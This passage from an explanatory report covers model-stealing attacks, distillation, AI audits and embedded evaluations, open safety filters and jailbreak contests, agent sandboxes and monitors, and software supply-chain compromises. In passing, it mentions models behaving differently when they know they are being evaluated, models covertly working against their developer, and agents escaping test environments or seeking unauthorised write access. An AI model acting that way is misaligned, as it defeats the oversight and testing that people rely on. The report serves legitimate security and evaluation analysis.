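| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

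OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct and asked the team not to publish the last two. The team deleted the data it had extracted. The last layer is a small part of a model. In Meta's LLaMA 65B, it would account for about 0.4 per cent of the parameters. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to reach deeper layers, because the steps before the last one are not simple multiplications.

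Their blog post, also called *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), dates the idea to 2020. The team realised in October 2023 that it would work on commercial services, built a working attack in November and told the affected companies in December. Google changed its API after the usual 90-day disclosure period, OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024, and the paper came out that month. Both companies restricted queries that combined the bias setting with log-probabilities. This makes the attack considerably more expensive but does not rule it out, because the team also had versions that needed no probabilities. Anthropic had never offered the bias setting, so its models were not vulnerable.

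Publishing this attack probably did OpenAI and Google little harm, because the researchers waited for the fixes. A second team had found the same weakness independently, which suggests that keeping it secret would not have protected anyone for long. The leak came from two convenient features of an API, so keeping testing tools secret would not have prevented it.

### Copying a model through its answers

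A rival can copy much of a model's behaviour without recovering any of its parameters, by sending it many questions and training another model on the answers. This technique is called distillation. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had evidence that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. DeepSeek replied in a *Nature* paper that September that it had not deliberately trained on OpenAI's answers, although some of the web pages it had collected contained them.

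The accusations became more specific in February 2026. Google described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts meant to make its Gemini models reveal their full reasoning. Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That averages under 700 exchanges per account, so many of them may have looked like ordinary customers. Both developers based their claims on their own logs, which outsiders cannot check, and neither showed how much of any rival's performance came from copying.

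Open testing tools make little difference to this threat. Inspect can send thousands of questions and save the answers, but any competent engineer could write a short program to do the same. The developers' countermeasures also affect testers. A company that blocks accounts for sending unusual numbers of difficult questions may block an independent evaluator, and a company that hides its model's reasoning from rivals also keeps it from outside researchers.

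### Whether text answers are enough for an audit

Casper and colleagues argue that auditors who see only a model's inputs and outputs cannot do a rigorous job. An auditor can find failures by asking the model questions, but cannot prove that there are none, because there are far too many possible questions to try them all. If a model fails in one conversation out of a million, an auditor who tries 10,000 at random has about a 1 per cent chance of seeing the failure. An auditor with access to the model's gradients can use them to guide the search towards the failure instead of sampling at random.

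Black-box results can also mislead. A developer that knows the test questions can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. Auditors cannot tell whether the model refused a request or a filter blocked it, and they cannot rely on the model's account of its reasons, which often doesn't match what it did. Auditors may also miss abilities that safety training has hidden but not removed. Several research teams have undone such training by retraining a model on a small number of harmful examples.

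*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that regulators should require at least black-box access, because it yields concrete evidence about the system people actually use. Black-box tests also work on any kind of model, and auditors can easily repeat them. Google went further when it lobbied the European Union in 2021, claiming there would always be better ways to check an AI system than reading its source code. Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated.

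A developer can also share its test methods and results instead of its model. Before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models, OpenAI retrained them on harmful material to see how dangerous they could become. Because this took a lot of computing power, it asked outside assessors to review its work rather than repeat the tests. OpenAI made changes in response to their comments. But such reviewers depend on the developer to report its results honestly and completely.

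*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* also argues that black-box results reflect how a system behaves in practice, but this now looks doubtful for the most capable models. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) cites joint work with OpenAI showing that models behave differently when they know they are being evaluated. Reading activations might reveal the difference, although Casper and colleagues admit that methods for interpreting them are imperfect. One of their co-authors, Marius Hobbhahn, runs Apollo Research, which does this kind of evaluation and so has an interest in wider access.

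Much of the software for white-box tests is already public, so the scarce resource in this dispute is access to the models. Researchers use the software on open-weight models, and developers can run it on their own models. Outside evaluators need a developer's permission for this access unless the weights are public. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports since 2023. METR produced 12 of them in partnership with a developer, and the other three cover models from DeepSeek and Qwen, whose weights anyone can download.

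### Testing the weights without holding them

An interface can run an outsider's method on the developer's machines and return only the results. With OpenAI's retraining service, for example, a customer uploads sample questions and answers, OpenAI trains a copy of the model on them, and the customer can query the copy but not download it. The National Deep Inference Fabric, an American academic project, accepts code that reads or changes a model's activations. Tinker, which Thinking Machines Lab launched in October 2025, lets users write their own training procedure and runs each step on the company's computers. Both began with open-weight models, so neither had to keep the weights secret from users.

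A developer of a proprietary model would have to restrict what such an interface returns. A tight limit on output would make copying the weights impractical, but even a small output can contain an algorithmic insight, and the limit would also rule out some legitimate research. Casper and colleagues describe an arrangement in which auditors develop their tests with full access to a mock model and mock data, then submit the tests to run on the real model and data. The code for the interface and the mock model could both be open source. Casper and colleagues also want a process for settling disputes when a developer objects to a request.

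Secure rooms give auditors more freedom. Volkov, Schroeder de Witt and Ladish propose using rooms like those in the intelligence and nuclear industries. Auditors would hand over their phones at the door, work with full access inside and take nothing out. A cheaper option is a laptop with no usable ports that shows only a remote session on the developer's system. Volkov and colleagues cite two leaks in which recipients had been given the weights themselves: a Mistral model that leaked in January 2024 through an employee of a partner company, and Meta's LLaMA, which appeared on a public forum a week after its announcement. They acknowledge that neither leak came from an audit, and they leave the cost of secure rooms for later work.

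Having auditors work in a secure room protects a model's weights better than it protects ideas, which auditors can remember after they leave. Casper and colleagues reply that a developer's own staff may pose a greater risk of leaks, because rivals regularly try to hire them. Financial auditors manage a similar problem with confidentiality contracts, training and rules on conflicts of interest. If the developer and the auditor do not trust each other with their secrets, they could also run the audit inside protected hardware.

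### OpenAI's agreements with outside evaluators

Some evaluators now work inside the company they are evaluating. Between 21 July and 11 August 2026, METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, each sent one researcher to OpenAI to examine how it monitors its own AI agents. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers on site, and the researchers used OpenAI devices that never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the researchers could not disclose what it removed.

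In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators the access an employee would have. On 16 November the company announced a first phase with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research, METR and Transluce evaluate AI models, and Goodfire specialises in interpreting what happens inside them.

| Assessor | Task | What it may see | What it may publish |
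|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether anyone would notice | Selected models and intermediate versions, relevant code and training data, monitoring records, approved staff | Two reports, subject to redaction |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a second task is under discussion | Intermediate versions of the model, records of training and tests, monitoring records | After the summer review, it said it expected more transparency in future |
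| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own alignment tests are good enough | A handful of models with raw chains of thought, selected tests, transcripts, safety documents | A report on released models only, subject to redaction |
| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging training runs | Models' internal activity, through Goodfire's own software | General findings; the main readers are OpenAI's researchers |

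Apollo Research, whose team of six will work at OpenAI for four months, has the most detailed published terms. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reports that OpenAI can withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, and chooses which employees the team may talk to. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes the rules on publication, which let OpenAI ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns in conversation with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

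Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit to OpenAI starting in early December. OpenAI approves the visiting staff and decides on each request for further access, and Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refused. Transluce can bring some of its own testing tools. It accepts no payment and will document its working conditions under AEF-1, a published standard for independent evaluations. Its full findings, including those on models that OpenAI uses only internally, go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

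Critics said this fell well short of Altman's promise, and Transluce itself says the access is not comparable to an employee's. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reported that METR had asked in October for code and infrastructure access close to what an employee studying the same questions would have. thezvi welcomes the projects but notes that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal messages. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that Nightingale's researchers said in December that the limits might leave Apollo unable to reach a definite conclusion.

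OpenAI answered that no standards yet exist for such evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects its relationships with assessors to deepen. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that assessors receive "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including source code.

Some of these restrictions plausibly serve security, since assessors who see training code and intermediate versions of a model could leak algorithmic insights. Limits on whom assessors may talk to are harder to justify on security grounds, because they also help a company keep embarrassing facts from its assessors. The right to describe redactions and refusals is an improvement on the summer review because readers will at least know where evidence is missing. They will still learn nothing from Transluce about models that OpenAI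 has not released.

### Attack tools in public hands

A tool that helps testers find weaknesses can help attackers find them too. People in computer security argued about this in April 1995, when Dan Farmer and Wietse Venema released SATAN, a free program that scanned networks for known weaknesses and explained how to fix them. Critics said it would help people who lacked the skill to break in on their own. One newspaper compared the release to mailing automatic rifles to random addresses, and Farmer lost his job at Silicon Graphics. He and Venema replied that intruders already knew about these weaknesses and that administrators needed an easy way to find them first.

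The statistics did not show the predicted wave of break-ins. CERT, the American centre that collected reports of security incidents, recorded 2,340 in 1994 and 2,412 in 1995, a rise of 3 per cent, although many victims never reported anything. Defenders did not make full use of the tool. In late 1996 Farmer scanned about 1,700 prominent websites, including those of banks and newspapers, and judged that over 60 per cent had serious weaknesses.

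Metasploit, which H. D. Moore started in 2003, strengthened the objection because it supplies working attacks. Its supporters say that a company may ignore a theoretical flaw until a tester uses it to break in. Both professional testers and criminals use the program widely. The security company Recorded Future counted 1,122 servers controlling Metasploit attacks in 2020, about a tenth of the attack servers it identified that year. Some probably belonged to legitimate testers, and the count does not measure how many criminals would have managed with another tool. Because the code is public, makers of security products can study it to recognise its standard traffic.

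Tools such as garak resemble SATAN when they send well-known attacks to a commercial model. The provider sees every attempt and can close the account, but it cannot always fix the weakness, whereas a network administrator usually could. Attackers also don't have to practise on the provider's service. Casper and colleagues note that researchers calculated several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 on an open-source model, where no provider was watching. Publishing a program that performs such calculations therefore puts proprietary models at risk.

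Withholding the program would also hurt smaller developers and academics, who have no large security team to write their own. A reasonable compromise is to publish the general program with known attacks and hold back new ones until the affected developers have had time to respond, as Carlini and colleagues did. This compromise works less well for an automated attacker tuned to one filter, such as the one Anthropic uses on its own filters, because it would keep producing new attacks after its release.

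### Secret questions in an open harness

The harness is the part of a testing tool that sends questions and scores answers. It can be open even when the questions are secret, just as a cipher can be public while its key is private. Outsiders can then look for mistakes in the scoring without seeing the questions.

Test questions need to be secret for two reasons. Some describe dangerous techniques in biology or hacking, and publishing the correct answers would be worse than publishing the questions. More often, the worry is that the questions will end up in a model's training data and the model will memorize the answers. In 2024 researchers at Scale AI measured this effect by writing new arithmetic problems to match a popular public set. Some models scored up to 8 per cent lower on the new problems, while the scores of the leading models at the time barely changed. A public test can therefore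 still be useful, but a good score on it is hard to interpret without a private test for comparison.

A tester can combine public and private questions. In a hypothetical example, a model gets 90 per cent on 200 public questions and 78 per cent on 200 equally difficult private ones. The 12-point gap is more than three times its standard error, so chance is unlikely to explain it. The method requires only that the tester assign questions to the two groups at random before publishing one of them.

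Test questions are harder to keep secret than answer keys because every question sent to an API passes through the developer's servers, where the developer could record it. A tester can ask the developer to agree by contract not to keep the questions, run the test in a secure room, or write new questions for each important test. Writing new questions is expensive when it requires specialists.

Permanent secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding wrong answers in the marking scheme or objecting to unfair questions. Testers can reduce this problem by retiring questions after a few rounds and publishing them. If they also publish a hash of the full set before the first test, anyone can later confirm that they did not swap questions after seeing the results.

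## Filters and sandboxes whose code is public

Filters and sandboxes have to stop, in daily use, the dangerous behaviour that testers look for in a model. Attackers can study either if the developer publishes it, but a copy of a filter helps them much more than the source code of a sandbox does.

### Fixed rules and learned boundaries

NVIDIA's OpenShell is an open-source sandbox for AI agents. An organisation lists what an agent may reach, and OpenShell refuses everything else. A rule can let an agent read from an approved online service but not write to it. The rules are written in plain text files, and according to NVIDIA's *Which open-source agent runtime lets me define security policies* (2026), compliance staff can review them without understanding the sandbox's internals. NVIDIA also says that nothing the model writes can influence how OpenShell enforces the rules.

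Someone who reads OpenShell's code may find a request that it handles wrongly. Engineers can then correct the mistake, and attacks that exploit it will fail on every updated copy.

A filter has no such line of code to correct. It scores each text and blocks those above a threshold. In training, the developer adjusts millions or billions of numbers until harmful examples tend to score high and harmless ones low. Nobody writes down the resulting boundary, so nobody can list the texts it misclassifies. Retraining moves the boundary, but similar attacks may still work, and a filter has no equivalent of Kerckhoffs's replaceable key. The developer can lower the threshold in seconds, but the filter will then block more harmless text.

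NVIDIA combined the two approaches in a test described in Biometric Update's *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents*. In twelve sessions totalling nine hours, AI agents tried to gain write access to a protected code repository. An AI reviewer made 416 decisions and one error, approving a proposal that included write access. OpenShell's fixed check rejected the resulting rules before they took effect. If the reviewer's errors were independent and continued at the same rate, an agent that made 1,000 proposals would have about a 91 per cent chance of getting at least one wrong approval. Nine hours of NVIDIA's own testing is little evidence of how well the fixed check would withstand a longer attack.

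Developers still need filters alongside sandboxes because fixed rules cannot account for meaning. Trend Micro, a security company, points out that OpenShell controls what an agent can run but does not inspect the messages that agents send each other. A sandbox also cannot distinguish a student's chemistry question from one asked by someone planning a weapon.

### How a filter fits around a model

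An input filter reads the user's request before the model answers, and an output filter reads the answer. According to Meta's *Llama-Guard-4-12B*, filtering inputs stops a harmful request early, while filtering outputs gives the model a chance to answer it safely. In some of Meta's internal tests, input filtering prevented more violations but also caused more refusals.

Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers, which the company described in early 2025, filtered both. The output filter scores the answer after every token and cuts it off if the score passes the threshold, so users don't have to wait for a complete answer. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, trained the filters in four steps:

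1. They wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden subjects. Explaining the properties of household chemicals is permitted, for example, and purifying restricted chemicals is forbidden.
2. A language model without safety training wrote questions and answers on all the subjects.
3. Other software varied these examples by translating them, rewording them and adding known attack techniques.
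4. The team trained language models to tell the harmful examples from the harmless ones. They added a large set of ordinary questions so that the filters would not block too much.

The developer of such a filter can publish its method, written policy, training data or weights, which differ in how useful they are to an attacker.

| What the developer publishes | What other people can do with it | What an attacker gains |
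|---|---|---|
| Method | Build a filter of their own | A general idea of what the filter looks for |
| Written policy | Object to what it forbids or permits | A list of forbidden subjects, most of which he could guess |
| Training data | Find gaps and wrongly labelled examples | Any dangerous answers in the data, and the means to train a similar filter |
| Weights | Run the filter and measure its errors | A private copy to practise on |

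Publishing a filter's weights can also expose a proprietary model, because developers often build filters from models they already have. Sharma and colleagues built theirs from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic sold as a service, so anyone who received one of these filters would have the weights of a slightly altered commercial model. Meta built Llama Guard 4 from Llama 4 Scout, and OpenAI built its gpt-oss-safeguard filters from its gpt-oss models. People could already download the weights of those models, so Meta and OpenAI risked less by publishing the filters.

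### Open filters from Meta and OpenAI

Llama Guard 4, released in April 2025, sorts requests and answers into 14 published categories of harm, such as violent crime and privacy. Anyone who accepts Meta's licence can download it, but companies with more than 700 million monthly users must ask for permission. On Meta's own test set, it caught 69 per cent of harmful English answers and wrongly flagged 11 per cent of harmless ones. In seven other languages, it caught only 43 per cent on average.

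At those error rates, most of the filter's alarms would be false on a service where harmful answers are rare. If 1,000 out of 100,000 answers were harmful, the filter would catch 690 of them but also flag 10,890 harmless answers, so about 94 per cent of its alarms would be false. Test sets often contain many borderline cases, so the filter might raise fewer false alarms in everyday use.

Meta also uses a larger open-source system, LlamaFirewall, in its own products. Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues describe its three main parts in *LlamaFirewall* (2025). PromptGuard 2 is a small filter that detects attempts to override a model's instructions. AlignmentCheck, which is experimental, uses a larger language model to check whether an agent is still pursuing the user's goal. CodeShield uses fixed rules to find insecure code in the programs an agent writes. In one test, it found 79 per cent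 of the insecure code, and 96 per cent of its warnings were correct.

The team tested the first two parts on recorded runs of agents built on ten different models. Together they cut successful attacks from 17.6 to 1.75 per cent, while the share of tasks the agents completed fell from 47.7 to 42.7 per cent. Chennabasappa and colleagues acknowledge that the test covered a narrow class of attacks. Because the runs were recordings, nobody was adjusting the attacks to get past these filters.

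OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (October 2025) announced two open-weight filters. Most filters learn a policy from labelled examples, but these read a written policy along with each text and reason about whether the text breaks it. A company can therefore change the policy without retraining the filter. The policy is the nearest thing to a secret key in any of these designs, since its owner can keep it private and replace it quickly. But it is a poor key, because someone who wants help with a weapon can guess that the policy forbids that.

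OpenAI based its gpt-oss-safeguard filters on Safety Reasoner, an internal tool that it did not release. *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the two released models labelled a text correctly under every policy at once in 46.3 and 43.6 per cent of cases, compared with 52.2 per cent for Safety Reasoner. All three performed about equally well on an older moderation test. Keeping the internal model separate reduces the risk of attack but does not remove it, because an attack developed on a released model might also work on the internal one.

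The reasoning takes a lot of computing power, up to 16 per cent of the total in some of OpenAI's recent launches. OpenAI uses smaller filters to decide which texts need the reasoning. It also says that a filter trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate.

### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published the general method behind its filters but not the weights of the ones it uses. Sharma and colleagues published the constitutions from their experiments but left out some details of the method "to preserve system security".

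According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 183 outsiders spent more than 3,000 hours over two months attacking a prototype of the filters. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning a single technique that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. Nobody found one, though a fault in the software around the filter made it seem that one participant had.

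The prototype refused too many harmless requests, so Anthropic built a more practical version. In an automated test with 10,000 attacks, the new version reduced the share that succeeded from 86 to 4.4 per cent. It required 23.7 per cent more computing power, and its refusal rate on ordinary traffic was 0.38 percentage points higher, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

In February 2025, 339 people spent a total of about 3,700 hours attacking a public demonstration. On the sixth and seventh days, four got through all eight questions, one with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000. The programmer Simon Willison had objected to the focus on universal jailbreaks because a technique that worked on only some of the questions would also reveal worrying gaps.

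In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested several newer designs. The main change was an "exchange" filter, which reads each answer together with the request that prompted it. The later designs save computing power by checking everything with a lightweight filter and sending only suspicious exchanges to a stronger one. The table shows the number of high-risk vulnerabilities, defined as attacks that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of the eight questions.

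| Design | Testers' queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Rate per 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 |
| Exchange filter | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 |
| Two stages with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 |

Computing costs and refusals of harmless queries both fell sharply. Anthropic says the last design adds about 1 per cent to the cost of computing and refused 0.05 per cent of harmless queries during a month of real traffic. The evidence that it is also the most secure is weaker, because even if it were only as good as the exchange filter, there would have been about a 50 per cent chance that testers found at most one vulnerability in 198,000 queries. No tester has found a universal jailbreak for it, but experts working outside the reward programme did find some for the two-stage design without a probe.

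Anthropic's probe is a simple calculation on Claude's activations. Other developers could not use it because their models produce different activations, and an attacker could not practise on it without Claude's weights. Publishing it could still reveal Claude's hidden width, because a probe on one layer contains one number for each activation it reads. OpenAI asked researchers to withhold the hidden width of two of its own models.

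### Whether to release a filter's weights

Researchers have repeatedly got harmful text past openly released filters, and Meta warns that attacks might bypass Llama Guard 4. With a private copy of a filter, an attacker can search for text it misses faster and without being observed. Anthropic's testers took about 1,700 hours to send 198,000 queries to the newest filter design. The smaller version of PromptGuard 2 checks a text in 19.3 milliseconds, so one processor could run 198,000 checks in about an hour. The attacker would still have to get a useful answer from the protected model.

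Small developers benefit most from release. A discussion forum may have no labelled examples and no staff to train a filter. Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* describes ROOST, a $27 million non-profit that OpenAI, Google, Discord and Roblox formed to build shared safety tools for such organisations. ROOST welcomed gpt-oss-safeguard as a resource that nobody can withdraw, but ROOST is not a disinterested judge, because OpenAI helped found it. Permanence also means that OpenAI cannot recall the filter if it turns out to be badly flawed.

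Publishing only the method also helps, but mainly developers who can train their own filters. One open-weight filter, *HaloGuard 1.0-4B*, is built on the open model Qwen3.5, and its developer, astroware, calls it "constitutional". Anthropic uses the same word for its method, but this does not prove that astroware followed that method.

Outsiders who have the weights can also check a developer's figures and measure what it left out. A company in Thailand could find out how well Llama Guard 4 handles Thai instead of relying on an average over seven languages. OpenAI published a bias test for gpt-oss-safeguard, but it tested the models as chatbots, a use it advises against. Anyone can now test whether the models, used as filters, treat posts about different groups equally, whereas users of a secret filter see only that something blocked their request.

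Secrecy may also protect a filter only briefly. The winner of Anthropic's public contest got past the company's filter in less than a week without having a copy of it. Anthropic points out that the contest was easier than a real attack, because an automatic grader told participants whether they had succeeded and the company didn't update the filter in response to their attempts. On a live service, Anthropic can investigate accounts that keep triggering the filter and retrain the filter. Secrecy therefore gives the developer time, which is valuable if the developer uses it and if a single successful attack could be disastrous. A forum that wants to block insults loses little if a determined user gets through, so an open filter is usually the better choice there.

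### NVIDIA's Open Agent Safety Platform

On 28 September 2026, NVIDIA announced a platform that combines OpenShell with a monitor called Sentry. Several AI developers had recently reported that their agents had broken out of test environments. NVIDIA (2026) compares its approach to that of web browsers, which became safer when they began to isolate each page instead of trusting its code.

In OpenShell, an agent can reach the network only through a supervisor program that checks its requests against the organisation's rules. According to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Rallies Over 100 Partners For Open Agent Safety Platform Launch*, the supervisor can also use formal logic to verify which permissions a set of rules would grant. The agent can use a service without seeing the password or key for it.

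Sentry runs on NVIDIA's BlueField-4, a separate processor that handles network traffic. Help Net Security's *NVIDIA wants AI agent safety enforced in silicon* (2026) reports that in NVIDIA's Vera Rubin POD design, this processor sits on the path between the agent and its AI model. From there, Sentry can monitor the agent and cut it off, within milliseconds according to NVIDIA. Because Sentry runs on a different chip, it would still be monitoring an agent that took over the computer running OpenShell.

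OpenShell has a permissive open-source licence, and other companies can adapt it to Arm and Intel processors. Sentry is an optional, proprietary part of the design and requires NVIDIA's hardware. HotHardware noted at the launch that NVIDIA had given few details about how it detects threats.

NVIDIA's security argument supports running the monitor on separate hardware, but it doesn't show that the monitor's code has to be secret. Reading the code wouldn't give an agent on the main processor a connection to the BlueField chip. The agent might find a bug in how Sentry handles traffic, but NVIDIA could patch it. Secrecy is more useful for the patterns and thresholds Sentry uses to recognise a misbehaving agent, but NVIDIA could keep those in private settings and publish the rest.

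Commercial motives explain the division better. Free software that also runs on rivals' processors encourages organisations to write their rules in NVIDIA's format, and those that later want the independent monitor have to buy NVIDIA's chips. When OpenShell first appeared in March 2026, Ashley (2026) asked in *OpenShell Redraws the Agent Control Plane* whether it was an open standard or a product launch. The reason may be partly technical, since Sentry depends on NVIDIA's software for BlueField chips and would take work to adapt. But NVIDIA also helped to start Caliptra, the open design for attestation hardware, so it is willing to make some security hardware designs public.

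Sentry, the monitor, is closed-source, which is a drawback for a developer with a proprietary model. The developer cannot read the code that inspects traffic between agents and the model, including the agents' reasoning.

### A rule for deciding what to publish

A reasonable rule is to publish the parts of a safeguard whose flaws the developer can permanently fix, and to withhold the parts that an attacker could practise on in private or that contain a proprietary model. This rule suits safeguards against severe harm, where one successful attack matters a great deal.

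OpenShell's code and rule format pass this test easily. An organisation's own rules also pass, because they are simple to correct, but an intruder could learn from them which services an agent can reach. The organisation should therefore keep them private, like the settings of a traffic cap.

Anthropic could safely publish the software that connects the Constitutional Classifiers to the model, since faults there are ordinary bugs. It could also publish the general method and the constitution. Publishing the weights of the deployed filters would be unsafe because attackers could practise on them, and any filter made from a Claude model would expose most of that model. The training data is also unsafe to publish, since it includes harmful answers and would help someone build a close imitation of the filters.

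The remaining details of the method are the hardest to judge. A complete description might let an attacker train an imitation of the filter without Anthropic's data, but the imitation would be useful only if attacks that beat it also beat the original. Anthropic could measure this before publishing by asking a separate team to build a filter from the draft paper and find attacks that beat it, then trying those attacks on the real filter.

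## Open-source components as a route to the weights

Developers of proprietary models run a lot of open-source software written by others. A server that handles customers' requests needs an operating system, a serving engine (the program that loads the weights and runs the model), mathematical libraries and a file format for the weights. In 2020, for example, OpenAI standardised on PyTorch, an open-source library for building models. This software contains no secrets itself, but some of it reads the weights directly, and some runs on machines that hold passwords and access keys.

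A component can expose secrets even without an attacker. In March 2023 a bug in redis-py, an open-source library that ChatGPT used to fetch stored data, let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI said the bug might also have exposed payment details of 1.2 per cent of the subscribers who were active during a nine-hour period.

### From a compromised package to a stolen key

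Programmers usually get outside code through an installer, which downloads a package from a public repository such as PyPI (for Python) or npm (for JavaScript). The installer also fetches every other package that the first one needs. An attacker can take advantage of this in five steps:

1. He steals the credentials that a project uses to publish new versions.
2. He publishes a version that works normally but contains extra code.
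3. A company's build system, which assembles and tests its software, automatically installs the new version.
4. The extra code runs and searches the machine for passwords and access keys.
5. It sends them to a server that the attacker controls.

The stolen keys may let the attacker into other systems or let him publish another malicious package. To reach a model's weights, he would need a key to the system that stores them, and he might still have to get past a second person's approval and a cap on outgoing data. The cap would not prevent the theft of the key, because a key is too small for the cap to delay.

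Allowing connections only to approved destinations would help more. Eric Paulsen of the software company Coder recommends this, along with credentials that expire within an hour, in Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft's official Python agent framework* (2026). On 17 November 2026 someone published two malicious versions of Microsoft's Agent Framework, an open-source toolkit with about 190,000 downloads a month. The added code ran whenever Python started, even if nobody used the toolkit. PyPI quarantined the first version, but the attacker could still upload the second.

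### Heartbleed, Log4Shell and xz

Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, showed how little support a widely used component could have. It became public on 7 April 2014, after researchers at Google and the Finnish company Codenomicon found it separately. An attacker could send OpenSSL a short message, claim that it was much longer, and get back up to 64 kilobytes of adjacent memory. The flaw had been in released versions for two years and affected about half a million websites. When the internet company Cloudflare challenged the public to steal a test server's private key this way, several people succeeded within about a day.

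Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, let an attacker read up to 64 kilobytes of a server's memory per request. Reading a one-terabyte model this way would take more than 15 million requests, even if the weights were in the affected memory and no piece came back twice, so a flaw like Heartbleed is a greater danger to keys than to weights. When the flaw was discovered, OpenSSL had one full-time developer and received about $2,000 a year in donations. Technology companies responded by jointly paying for more developers.

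The main difficulty with Log4Shell, a flaw in the free Java library Log4j, was finding out who used the library. Log4j records events in a program's log. If the text it recorded contained a certain kind of instruction, it could fetch code from another computer and run it, so an attacker might only have to type the instruction into a search box. Chen Zhaojun of Alibaba's cloud security team reported the flaw privately in November 2021, and it became public on 9 December. Google counted more than 17,000 affected packages in Java's main repository, about 4 per cent of the total. Many contained Log4j only because another package needed it, so their users had no reason to know it was there. A US government review board predicted in 2022 that vulnerable copies would remain in use for a decade or longer. The episode strengthened the case for keeping inventories of software components.

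The attack on xz, a compression library, exploited trust between volunteers. An account named Jia Tan began contributing useful patches in 2021. Other accounts, probably fake, pressed the library's overworked maintainer to accept help, and by 2023 Jia Tan was publishing releases. Two versions released in February and March 2024 contained a backdoor that let the holder of a secret key run commands through the remote login service on some Linux systems. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that logins took half a second longer than usual and traced the delay to xz. He announced the backdoor on 29 March, before it had reached most stable versions of Linux. Nobody has publicly established who was behind the account.

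The attacker, who used the name Jia Tan, left part of the xz backdoor out of the public source repository and put it only in the release archives from which Linux distributors built their copies. Some projects have since switched to building directly from the repository. In April 2024, two open-source foundations warned that strangers had tried to take over a JavaScript project in a similar way. Money alone would not have exposed Jia Tan, but a second paid maintainer would have made the original maintainer less dependent on a stranger.

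### Flaws in the engines that run models

Serving engines are large programs written in languages such as C++, in which programmers manage memory by hand. *Breaking Local AI Runtimes* (Tokarev and Itach, 2026), published with a talk at the DEF CON hacking conference in August, describes ten flaws in llama.cpp. This open-source engine runs open-weight models on people's own machines and underlies popular programs such as Ollama.

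The two most serious flaws involve an optional setting that unloads an idle model to save memory. The server checks that the model is loaded, then starts reading a long request. If the model unloads before the server finishes reading, the server still uses memory that may by then contain an attacker's data. The researchers controlled the address that the server read from in about one attempt in a hundred. Taking over the server would have required further steps, but they ran their own code through a related flaw in an older Android version.

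Tokarev and Itach say that they reported the first flaw in July 2025 and that the project closed several reports without fixing the flaws. Five of the ten flaws were still unpatched on 1 June 2026. This is the researchers' side of the dispute. The server flaws matter only where someone has turned the setting on. Because the code was open, the researchers could write and publish the missing patches themselves, which users of a closed engine could not have done.

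Most people who use llama.cpp run models whose weights are already public. Similar mistakes would do more harm in an engine that handles secret weights, such as one running on a customer's own machines. SecWest's *AI Security at Scale* reports a recurring problem with model files in vLLM, SGLang and other engines. Each number in a file may be valid by itself, but the combination can make the engine read or write outside the memory it has set aside.

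### The compromises of Trivy and LiteLLM

Trivy is an open-source scanner that looks for known flaws in software. Companies run it in their build systems, where it can often access the keys for publishing their own products. *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026), from Trivy's maintainer Aqua Security, gives a timeline of an attack on the scanner. In late February 2026, attackers used a misconfiguration to steal an access token. Aqua disclosed this on 1 March and replaced its credentials, but missed some. On 19 March the attackers published a malicious version of Trivy and redirected at least 75 of the 77 version labels of a companion tool to their own code. That code stole credentials before running the real scan, so users saw the results they expected.

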